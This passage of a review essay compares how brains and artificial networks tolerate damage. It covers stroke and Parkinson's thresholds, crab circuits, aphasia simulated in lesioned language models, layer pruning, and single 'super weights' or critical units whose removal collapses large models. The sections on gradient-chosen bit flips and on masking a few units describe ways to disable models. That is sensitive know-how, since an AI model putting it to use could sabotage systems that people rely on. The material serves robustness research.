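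García and colleagues also cite two cases that look even more extreme. A French civil servant with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, had apparently lost about three quarters of his brain but still held down his job. His IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95% of people. Fluid that builds up slowly compresses tissue without killing it, so he may have lost a much smaller share of his neurons. The other case is a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that normally holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. She had learned to speak and walk somewhat late, and her speech and movements were imprecise, but she lived independently. However, her brain had developed without a cerebellum, which is different from losing one.

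Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere, and with it about half of the cortex, in children with severe epilepsy. Most of these children can walk and talk afterwards, but they lose half of their field of vision and fine control of the opposite hand. In 2022, Granovetter and colleagues tested word and face recognition in such patients, whose median age was about 17. The patients averaged more than 80% correct whichever hemisphere they had lost, though they did reliably worse than people with both hemispheres. They had had years to relearn after surgery, and the healthy hemisphere may have taken over some functions before it.

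### Parkinson's disease and the threshold for symptoms

In Parkinson's disease, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger needed to control movement, gradually die. The traditional estimate is that stiffness, slowness and tremor appear only after half or more of these neurons have died. Cheng, Ulane and Burke argued in 2010 that symptoms appear when closer to 30% have died, but that patients have already lost at least half of the terminals, the nerve endings that release the dopamine.

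Part of this tolerance may arise because dopamine terminals both release dopamine into the fluid around them and take it back up. If all the terminals together release dopamine at a rate R and remove it at a rate k times its concentration, the concentration settles at R/k, where release equals removal. If only a fraction s of the terminals survive, release falls to sR and removal to sk times the concentration, so the concentration still settles at R/k. Bergstrom and Garris found evidence for this "passive stabilization" in rats in 2003. It can work only while the surviving terminals are close enough together for dopamine to spread between them.

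Late symptoms don't necessarily mean that Parkinson's disease has a tipping point. Movement problems usually worsen over years once they appear, and loss of smell and disturbed sleep often begin long before them. Doctors traditionally diagnose the disease from visible movement problems, so part of the apparent threshold comes from how they diagnose it. Glaucoma has a similar threshold. In 2000, Kerrigan-Baumrind and colleagues found that a standard visual field test became abnormal only after the eye had lost at least 25% to 35% of the neurons that connect it to the brain.

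### Small lesions that do great harm

A lacune in the internal capsule, a narrow band of fibres deep in the brain, can cause paralysis even when one of the same size elsewhere would cause no symptoms. The cortex has billions of neurons, but its main pathway for voluntary movement, which runs through the capsule, narrows to about a million fibres on each side. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher described such strokes in the 1960s. The patient loses strength in the face, arm and leg on one side but can still feel, see and speak.

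The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, has even more dangerous bottlenecks. A stroke in the front of the pons, its middle part, can cut nearly all the pathways from the cortex to the muscles. The patient is "locked in", awake and aware but usually able to move only the eyes and eyelids. Damage further back can leave the patient unconscious. In a 2016 study, Fischer and colleagues compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. One small region in the upper pons was damaged in 10 of the 12 coma cases but in only one of the other 24.

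The thalamus relays signals to the cortex. In some people, a single small artery supplies the middle of the thalamus on both sides, and a clot in that artery can leave them drowsy or comatose. Damage on only one side is usually much less serious.

Whether several brain networks meet in a cortical area is a better guide to its importance than how many connections it has. Warren and colleagues (2014) studied 30 patients with lesions in places that network analysis had identified as hubs. The 19 patients with lesions where several networks meet had severe deficits that affected many abilities. The other 11 had lesions in areas with very many connections, mostly within one network, and their deficits were narrower.

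Strokes don't necessarily happen where they would do the most harm, because their location depends on which blood vessels fail. The worst possible small lesion in a human brain is therefore at least as harmful as the worst small stroke observed. Biologists can search for such weak points far more thoroughly in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, because it has only 302 neurons and they can kill each one separately with a laser. Avery and Horvitz showed in 1987 that the worm can't feed properly without M4, a neuron that controls part of its throat. They later found that the throat muscle keeps pumping even after all 20 of the throat's own neurons are killed, but food doesn't get through without M4. One neuron in 302 is the same proportion as about 285 million in a human brain, which partly explains why losing a single neuron can harm the worm so much.

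A malformed patch of cortex a centimetre or two across can start a seizure that spreads through both hemispheres, and removing the patch often stops the attacks. In these cases, the brain copes better with missing tissue than with tissue that sends the wrong signals. Surgeons remove a hemisphere for the same reason. CG had both kinds of damage, since she had prolonged convulsions within a year of her haemorrhage.

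### A crab rhythm that fails abruptly

The clearest example of sudden failure comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons in a crab's stomach. It produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. The ganglion keeps producing this rhythm in a dish, so Eve Marder's group at Brandeis University could warm it and record its activity. Tang and colleagues reported in 2010 that the rhythm sped up about fourfold as the temperature rose from 7°C to 23°C, but each group kept firing at almost exactly the same point in the cycle.

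In a second study, published in 2012, Tang and colleagues found that at more extreme temperatures the circuits "crashed", losing their rhythm altogether, and recovered when the temperature returned to normal. The crabs' circuits behaved almost identically at moderate temperatures but differed from animal to animal in the heat. Above 23°C, circuits from crabs kept in warm water for at least three weeks held a more regular rhythm than those from crabs kept in cold water.

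As the temperature rises, the rhythm's timing stays robust over a wide range, then fails catastrophically with little warning. Measurements at 15°C would not show which animal's circuit will fail first. Heat also changes every neuron and synapse at once, so the crab can't fall back on unaffected parts.

A 2004 computer study by Prinz, Bucher and Marder may explain why animals with the same rhythm fail differently. They simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit, varying the neuron properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, and some of these had very different settings. Two crabs may therefore produce the same rhythm with different settings and have different weaknesses.

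### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists distinguish two ways a system can survive the loss of a part. Redundancy means it has spare copies of the part. Degeneracy, in the sense Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out in 2001, means structurally different parts can do the same job. The term does not imply decline here.

Redundancy is a good explanation for why the brain tolerates the slow loss of neurons in old age and in early Parkinson's disease, because many similar neurons do similar work. The worm provides a clear example. The sister cell of its M4 neuron normally dies during development, but in mutants where it survives, Avery and Horvitz found that it could sometimes take over when they killed M4, although it did the job less well. Redundancy protects less against a cause that attacks all the similar neurons. Parkinson's disease kills one type of neuron in particular, so having many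 of them delays the symptoms but doesn't prevent them.

Degeneracy better explains what happens after surgeons remove a hemisphere. In a child, the right hemisphere can learn to support language even though it isn't a copy of the left. Degeneracy also explains why crabs with the same rhythm break down at different levels of stress. Different parts or settings may be equivalent under ordinary conditions but not under stress.

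Investigators often can't distinguish the two from lesions alone. In both cases, losing either part does little harm and losing both does a lot, so the interaction measure γ is positive. Investigators have to examine the parts themselves or apply a stress that affects them differently. This is one reason CG's case remains unexplained. García and colleagues consider several explanations, including rewiring and a reserve built up through education and an active life, and find none sufficient.

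They also suggest that CG's second stroke may have undone some effects of the first. This has happened in other patients, one of whom acquired a foreign accent after one stroke and lost it after another. In such cases the second lesion reduces the total harm, which neither redundancy nor degeneracy would predict. More likely, the first lesion upset a balance and the second partly restored it. Redundancy and degeneracy also don't apply to M4 in a normal worm or to the front of the pons, because nothing else can perform their functions.

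### Networks that misread words as patients do

Experimenters can test these ideas more directly in artificial networks, because they can damage the same network thousands of times. If a damaged network makes the same mistakes as patients, the mistakes may come from how both store information.

This approach had an early success with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder acquired through brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and visual errors, such as reading "thing" as "think". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, point out that these symptoms occur together in virtually all known patients. This was puzzling because the two kinds of error seem to require separate injuries.

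Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered an explanation in 1991. They trained a network to convert the spelling of 40 short words into their meanings, represented by 68 features such as whether the thing is soft or can move. Connections back and forth among the meaning units and a group of helper units adjusted the network's rough first output step by step until it reached the nearest stable pattern, called an attractor, which was the meaning of a known word. All the starting points that lead to the same attractor form its basin.

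Damage moves the boundaries between basins, so a starting point that used to lead to one word may now lead to a neighbouring word. Neighbouring words have related meanings, so the network makes errors of meaning. It also makes visual errors, because words with similar spellings have similar starting points, and the network relies on intact basins to lead these to different words. A single injury can therefore cause both kinds of error, and Hinton and Shallice found both wherever in the network they placed the damage.

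This network makes both semantic and visual errors whether its input is degraded or its connections are damaged. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that healthy people also make both kinds of error when they try to recognise degraded words. The mixture of errors therefore depends on the attractors and doesn't show whether degraded input or damage made the network settle in the wrong basin.

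### Whether the kind of damage matters

Hinton and Shallice cut connections, removed units and added noise. Many modellers have ignored the choice between such methods, assuming it makes no difference. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tested this assumption in a model of how people name objects in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*.

After a brain infection caused by the herpes simplex virus, patients often have more trouble naming living things than manufactured objects. People with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about words and objects, usually have similar trouble with both. In 2007, Lambon Ralph and colleagues reproduced this contrast in a single neural network. Cutting connections at random impaired the network's performance on both categories equally, as in dementia, while adding noise to the weights impaired its performance on animals more, as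 in the infection. This suggested that each disease might correspond to a different kind of damage.

Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies of the same type of network on each of two sets of 48 objects. They damaged every copy in four ways, ten times at each level of severity. They reproduced the original result with one set, but with the other, cutting connections made the networks worse at naming manufactured objects than animals. This pattern resembles neither disease, although a few stroke and tumour patients show it.

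| Damage | Harder to name, first set of objects | Harder to name, second set of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | no difference | manufactured objects |
| Adding noise to weights | animals | animals |
| Removing units | animals, slightly | manufactured objects, slightly |
| Shrinking all weights | animals | manufactured objects |

Each animal had about 42 features in the first set and 36 in the second. In both sets, animals resembled one another more than manufactured objects did, which made them easier to confuse. Further simulations showed that adding features to the animals in the second set could reproduce the results from the first. Having more features helped animals' names survive cut connections, while similarity between animals made the names more vulnerable. The equal impairment in the original model depended on a balance between these two effects.

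Guest and colleagues' other main example was a network that carries out everyday sequences of actions. They found that every kind of damage except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects on it, so the kind of damage matters more in some networks than in others. A damaged network's resemblance to a patient may come as much from its training examples as from the damage.

### Language models and aphasia

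Comparing modern language models with patients is more ambitious, because nobody designed these models to imitate patients. Most recent work concerns two classic types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar but understand fairly well, while those with Wernicke's speak fluently but make little sense.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared damage to selected components with random damage. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and an ordinary model of similar design. They trained copies of the models on transcripts from patients and noted which components contributed most to learning each type of aphasia. They then scrambled those components in the original models,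 up to 2% of the total, or about 20 of the 1,024 experts in the mixture-of-experts model.

The models' scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test fell as the damage grew. Damaging the selected components consistently lowered scores more than random damage of the same size. In the mixture-of-experts model, damaging the components linked to Wernicke's aphasia lowered scores more than damaging those linked to Broca's, while in the ordinary model the scores for the two converged. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) likewise reports that damaging chosen experts reproduced both types of aphasia. However, a falling score is weak evidence of aphasia. The intact models scored only 94 to 95 out of 100, and the test counts anything below 93.8 as aphasia, so almost any loss of ability would put a model below the cutoff.

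The analogy is weaker when symptoms are compared in detail. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models with about a billion weights each and set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component to zero. They used another AI model to score the resulting text and 6,000 samples of human speech for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the damaged models, but in very different proportions from those in the human speech.

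| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

A sixth of the human samples came from people without aphasia, so the rates among patients alone are probably higher. The models' repetition loops are partly an artefact, because the experiment always selected the most likely next word, which encourages loops. But the combinations of symptoms also differed. In a smaller set of texts that clinicians had labelled, 50 of the 306 human samples matched one of the classic types of aphasia, and none of the 255 model samples did.

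Other studies find much closer matches, but they search for the simulated damage that fits best. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* compares the image-describing model LLaVA with 278 patients who had named the same pictures. The experimenters added noise to one layer at a time, using 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, and repeated each with 50 random draws. They then looked for each patient's best match among the runs. For 97.8% of patients, some run matched the patient's number of responses in at least six of seven categories, such as correct answers, related words and invented words.

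With 200,000 runs to choose from, some would match a patient by luck. To check for this, the experimenters compared each patient with only five randomly chosen settings, and 34.9% of patients matched at least one of them in six or more categories. When the experimenters shuffled the categories independently, which destroyed any realistic combination of errors, 25.8% still had a match. The model's errors do combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but the advantage over chance is far smaller than 97.8% suggests.

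LLaVA also rarely made the common human error of substituting a real word that only sounds like the right one. Such errors made up at most 8.4% of its responses, even with damage to the most susceptible layer, compared with about 38% among patients who made mainly this kind of error. This is probably because the model handles words as pieces of text and doesn't look them up by sound.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict the location of a patient's lesion from the patient's errors, then gave it LLaVA's errors. They compared each predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions. But errors that resemble a patient's should tend to pass this test whatever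 produced them, because the prediction and the choice of patients both depend on the errors. The result supports a similarity in behaviour, but Fridriksson and colleagues agree that it doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows most directly how a search can produce a misleading match. In 11 models, the experimenters switched off attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer's attention layers, until the model's version of the Cinderella story or its instructions for making a sandwich sounded like those of a patient with aphasia. A classifier trained to recognise aphasia helped them choose the heads. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, and human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the answers they checked.

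The models' imitation of aphasia was fragile. Switching a single attention head back on usually ended it, but most of the resulting answers were garbled and only 13% sounded healthy. A person with Broca's aphasia speaks haltingly whatever the topic, but on other prompts the models produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, though their language was still poor.

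## What removing units or weights does to deep networks

Most deep networks can lose many of their weights, units or even layers with little effect on their scores, as long as a few critical parts remain. In some language models, the critical part is a single weight out of billions.

### Random cuts and the steep drop

*Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (Lusch, Weholt and colleagues, 2016) simulated brain injury by setting randomly chosen weights to zero in three image networks. One network read handwritten digits, one named objects, and one judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Accuracy fell a little at first, then dropped steeply and levelled off near chance. The drop reached its midpoint with about 12% of the weights zeroed in the object network, 38% in the digit network and 58% in the face network. The face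 network kept its original accuracy until more than half of its 134 million weights were zeroed.

Part of the flat stretch comes from how accuracy is defined. The digit network scores each possible digit and picks the highest, so damage can narrow the gap between the right answer and its rivals without causing an error. For one picture of a 2, the intact network gave the right answer a score of 0.99999. With 12% of the weights removed, that score was noticeably lower, but the network didn't make its first mistake until 30% were gone.

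Results varied a lot between random draws at the same level of damage. When Lusch and colleagues removed the digit network's largest weights first, accuracy collapsed much sooner than with random removal. When they removed the smallest first, deleting 69.4% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 91.5%. Engineers call the deliberate removal of unimportant parts pruning, and they use it to reduce the computing resources networks need. Pruning makes a network less tolerant of further damage. The pruned digit network reached the midpoint of its drop in accuracy after randomly losing about 25% of its remaining weights, compared with 38% before pruning.

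Tolerance also depends on what a network has learned. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced growing numbers of units, in random order, in networks trained on correctly labelled images and in networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. The memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer units were silenced. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so silencing a random unit is more likely to remove capacity the network is using. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

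Networks trained with dropout, which silenced 10% to 30% of their units at a time, kept nearly all their accuracy until about that share of units was removed. Beyond that point, the memorising networks lost accuracy quickly. They may make just enough copies of their information to survive the dropout used in training.

A unit's selectivity, or how strongly it favors one kind of object, is a poor guide to how much harm removing it will do. In the digit networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, the correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In another set of image classifiers, it was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm.

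*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) reports an early case in which the order of networks from most to least robust reversed between random and selected damage. Networks that had not memorised their training images tolerated random ablation better than those that had, but they were the most vulnerable when the experimenters removed the combinations of units that carried most of the activity.

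### Deleting whole layers

In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that image classifiers with residual connections could lose layers with little harm, while those without them could not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy. The first layer was again the exception, and models without it spread their predictions thinly over many words. Lad and colleagues think the first layer in effect finishes converting words into numbers, so deleting it gives the later layers input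 unlike anything they received in training.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that their order matters less than their presence. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports a more drastic change, in which running layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel instead of one after another raised perplexity by only 3.1 points.

Residual connections probably explain much of this tolerance. Because each layer adds its result to its input, the final output of a network with L layers is

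x_L = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_{L−1}),

where x₀ is the original input, f₁ is the first layer's calculation and x₁ is the running total after that layer. If the terms were independent, deleting one of 80 layers would remove only a small part of the sum. But each layer works on the running total, so deleting a layer also changes every later term.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reasoned that layers should be safe to delete if they barely change the running total. For every block of a given number of consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the input and output vectors. They then deleted the block with the smallest angle, which was usually deep in the network but before the last layer, and briefly retrained the model.

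As Gromov and colleagues removed layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed almost flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after the loss of 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. These percentages are for the least harmful removals the researchers could find, so they are a poor guide to random damage. In an 80-layer model, a random choice of 40 layers would include the crucial first layer half the time.

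Whether the drop is sudden depends partly on the measure. In the briefly retrained models, next-word prediction error rose slowly and steadily, even as the MMLU score collapsed. Without retraining, the prediction error jumped at about the point where the MMLU score collapsed.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss serious losses. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several small language models. With some retraining, the models typically kept about 80% or more of their scores on multiple-choice tests. Removing the layers cut Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 79.3% to 0.9%, and Qwen 2.5's from 89.4% to 2.1%. Retraining all the remaining weights on similar problems raised the scores only to 51.5% and 65.2%.

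The pruned models had lost basic skills that mathematics and programming require. On sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which required only a single-digit answer, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29%. One pruned model set out a word problem correctly, but then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Deleting certain single layers could impair arithmetic or make a model leave brackets unclosed in code. Summaries of news articles usually stayed almost as good. The position of the critical layers varied from model to model.

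Which layers are redundant therefore depends on the task. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues more generally that redundancy varies with the text and the measure an engineer uses to choose which layers to remove, so it is not a fixed property of a trained model.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on the network's design. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two 80-layer models that were trained on the same 250 billion tokens and differ mainly in where they rescale the values passing through them. In both models, apart from the first layer, removing a later layer did more harm than removing an earlier one, the opposite of the usual pattern in Gromov and colleagues' models. The early layers also mattered more in the newer design than in the conventional one. A design that makes better use of its layers may have fewer that can be removed without much harm.

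### One weight among billions

Deleting layers removes millions of weights at a time, often without much harm. But in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) stopped Llama-7B from writing sensible text by setting one of its roughly 7 billion weights, the "super weight", to zero. For comparison, they kept the super weight and removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

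| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Guessing would average about 29% on these tests, because all but one are multiple-choice. The exception requires predicting the last word of a passage, and removing the super weight cut accuracy on it from 73.5% to 0.5%.

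The super weight, w, is in the down-projection of an early block. It multiplies an input, x, that is already unusually large. Their product dominates the sum for one output, so that output is approximately wx, an enormous value that Yu and colleagues call a super activation.

The block then adds this value to the residual path, which carries it through the rest of the model. The value has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the value by 75%.

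Removing the super weight shifts probability towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, the removal roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a comma about ten times as likely.

Yu and colleagues also restored the super activation while leaving the super weight at zero. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. It multiplies a number at every position in the text, and its smaller effects at the other positions may account for the rest.

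Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had between one and three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. Further training to follow instructions did not change the super weights' positions in the models they checked.

Random damage would almost never reveal a super weight. Deleting 1,000 of 7 billion weights at random has about a 1 in 7 million chance of including it. Llama-7B is close to the extreme case where one of a network's 1,000 units supplies the whole output.

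### A few units among a billion

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes a wider search of 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The experimenters added random noise to a short passage 100 times and ranked each model's units by how much their activity changed. They then masked units one at a time, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 units, depending on the model.

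Masking 3 of the 1.1 billion units in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400. Masking 3 units in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. The damage was far milder, though still serious, in Qwen2.5-32B, where masking 45 units raised perplexity from 7 to about 100.

Masking critical units did little harm until all of them were masked. In the two small Llama models, for example, losing three of four critical units did only mild harm. The same experiment on a model with 70 billion weights used the question "What is the capital of France?" The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one of three critical units masked and 46% with two masked. With all three masked, the probability was 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens were more likely.

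After this treatment, three models with 70 to 72 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included science questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Random guessing would score about 25% on one of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, which offers four possible answers to each question, so the damaged models were apparently not giving usable answers at all.

The experimenters also masked up to 1,000 random units in the same three models. Averaged over ten trials, perplexity rose only gradually. Ten trials had almost no chance of hitting a complete critical set. In a model with 1.1 billion units, the chance that 1,000 random ones include three particular units is less than one in a quintillion (10¹⁸).

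Choosing units by obvious measures of importance also worked poorly. Masking up to 1,000 units chosen by the size of their activity, or by their gradient (an estimate of how much a small change in the unit would affect the model's error), raised perplexity only modestly. A search may therefore miss a weak point because it ranks units the wrong way. The figure of 3 to 45 units is likewise an upper limit on the number needed, since a better search might find a smaller set.

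Most of the critical units are outputs of down-projections in the first or last few layers. Masking one such output is equivalent to deleting every weight that feeds into it, or 11,008 weights in a typical model with 7 billion. This is more damage than removing one super weight, but the location of the damage matters more than the amount. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking four down-projection outputs raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, while masking the 1,000 top-ranked units in an earlier step of the feed-forward parts raised it only to 307.

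Models that also process images have the same weakness. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, masking four down-projection outputs made LLaVA fail on pictures of all ten kinds of object tested, from dogs to pencil boxes. The same four outputs were masked each time, two near the start of the language model and two near the end. In repeated trials, masking the same number of randomly chosen non-critical units had a negligible effect.

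InstructBLIP seemed much more robust than LLaVA, because it took the loss of between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection outputs to make it collapse. However, the units were ranked by activity alone in LLaVA and by activity multiplied by gradient in InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's language model is descended from Llama-7B, which fails when it loses a single "super weight". If that weight was still critical after the later training, a different ranking might have found a far smaller set of outputs whose loss causes collapse.

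The parts that process images usually tolerated more damage. LLaVA's descriptions fell to matching the pictures no better than chance only after its image encoder lost the most important 17% to 30% of its units, and the text was still fluent. But InstructBLIP failed in the same way after the component that links images to language lost only 0.3% to 1.6% of its units. Users might find this failure harder to notice than a collapse of the language model, because the damaged system can describe the wrong object in fluent sentences.

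### Experts that carry more than their share

A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward work among many separate experts, which might make it safer to remove some of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in four models in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They removed experts whose down-projections produced extreme values and compared the results with those of removing random experts.

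| Model | "Super experts" removed | Average score, intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

DeepSeek-R1's tests were different and harder, so its average isn't directly comparable with the others. Its results also show that perplexity can greatly understate damage. When Su and colleagues removed the ten experts, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, but its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, fell from 79% to zero.

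The mechanism resembles that of super weights. The extreme values from these experts enter the residual path and persist through almost all the later layers. They also help create "attention sinks", positions in the text that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse, which disturbs how the model distributes attention over the rest of the text.

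An expert contains millions of weights, so the damage might still require losing many of them. In a small test for the company Ceramic, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) searched four mixture-of-experts models for individual super weights. All four had suspicious spikes in activity, but deleting the weights that seemed responsible stopped only Qwen3 from writing coherently. Qwen3's three super weights were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

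Wesel suggests that the difference comes from training. Developers penalise a mixture-of-experts model for relying too heavily on a few experts. Most of the tested models had to spread the work evenly within each small batch of text, while Qwen3 had to do so only over a much larger batch. That may have left its experts freer to specialise. Wesel did not test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs.

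The three negative results are also uncertain, because the search covered only down-projections and some of the spikes remained after Wesel had removed every candidate. Critical weights might exist elsewhere in those models. So far, reliance on a few experts looks common in mixture-of-experts models, more so than reliance on a single weight.

Wesel's test also shows how much the scoring method matters. Without its super weights, Qwen3 wrote nonsense but still scored above chance on 570 MMLU questions. The scoring compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so the model could get an answer right even when it would never have written any of those letters.

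### Random flips that hit a single point of failure

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found that random bit flips occasionally hit a critical weight too, without a search to pick the target. They gave each bit in the 8-bit integer weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, a 0.03% chance of flipping. In most of 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal, but it went above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

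Liu and Chen replayed the flips from some of the failures one at a time and found that a single flip could cause a collapse. The weights they traced all multiplied the same input, which reached about 6 when most neighbouring inputs stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a flip changes a weight by Δw and the weight multiplies an input x, the output changes by xΔw. The same flip therefore changed the output about 30 times as much as it would have with an input of 0.2.

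This qualifies the encouraging result for 8-bit integers in LeNet5. The integer format limits how far a bit flip can change a weight, but it doesn't limit the input the weight multiplies.

Larger models also failed occasionally. Over 1,000 trials each, perplexity passed 100 in 0.1% of trials for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, 0.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates are low for such heavy damage. Each trial on Qwen2.5-7B flipped about 15.7 million bits. If a single flip caused each failure, a random flip has about a one in 450 million chance of making Qwen2.5-7B collapse.

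Qwen2.5-7B withstood millions of random bit flips in about 97% of trials. But when Liu and Chen used gradients to choose which bits to flip, between 2 and 18 flips were enough to push perplexity above 100 in all eight models they tested, including Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen then mixed each layer's inputs together so that no single number was exceptionally large. A simple version replaces the pair (a, 0) with (a/√2, a/√2). They adjusted the weights to compensate, so each model still computed the same function apart from rounding. None of the four larger models failed in 1,000 further trials. This could easily be luck for the two Llama models, which had failed only once each, but almost certainly isn't for Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times. Because its function did not change, much of Qwen2.5-7B's fragility must have come from the way it represented its calculations.

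### Weak points in networks and in brains

Three units out of 1.1 billion is the same proportion as about 235 neurons in a human brain. Nobody has found a group of human neurons that small whose loss would end a person's ability to use language. Even the small brainstem lesions that cause coma destroy far more cells.

A super activation can be thousands of times larger than the values around it. Firing rates are limited, so such concentration is less likely in single biological neurons.

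But nobody has searched a human brain the way these experimenters searched language models. Even a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so ordinary lesions can't show what losing a particular few would do. A few thousand small random lesions probably wouldn't have revealed Llama-7B's super weight either. The closest equivalent in living tissue is the cell-by-cell search that found M4 in the worm *C. elegans*.

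## How a disturbance spreads or dies out, and what compensates at once

A wrong value inside an artificial network does harm only if its effects reach the output. Later layers may amplify or dilute the error, and intact parts may compensate by changing their own activity. The same can happen in a brain when a neuron dies or fires at the wrong time.

### How far an error can grow

Testing every combination of failures is infeasible even for a small network. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 units that might lose 50 of them to radiation. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50 units, and engineers would have to test each one on every possible input. They can avoid this by proving an upper bound on the effect of losing any 50 units.

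El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, start with a network that has a single layer of units. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Losing a unit can therefore change the answer by no more than the size of its weight. Suppose the largest weight is w, the intact network is never wrong by more than ε′, and the user can accept an error of ε. The network can then safely lose any

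(ε − ε′) / w

units. If w is 0.01, ε′ is 0.02 and ε is 0.10, it can lose any eight. No better general guarantee is possible, because the units that fail might be the ones with the largest weights, on an input that drives them all close to 1.

In a deeper network, the error also passes through the later layers. Let each layer have N units, let w be the largest weight, and let K be the steepest slope of the function that each unit applies to its summed input. If every output of one layer is wrong by up to e, a unit in the next layer adds up N errors, each multiplied by at most w, and its function multiplies the total by at most K. The error can therefore grow by a factor of KNw in each layer, or (KNw)^d over d layers. The full bound sums such terms over every layer in which units fail.

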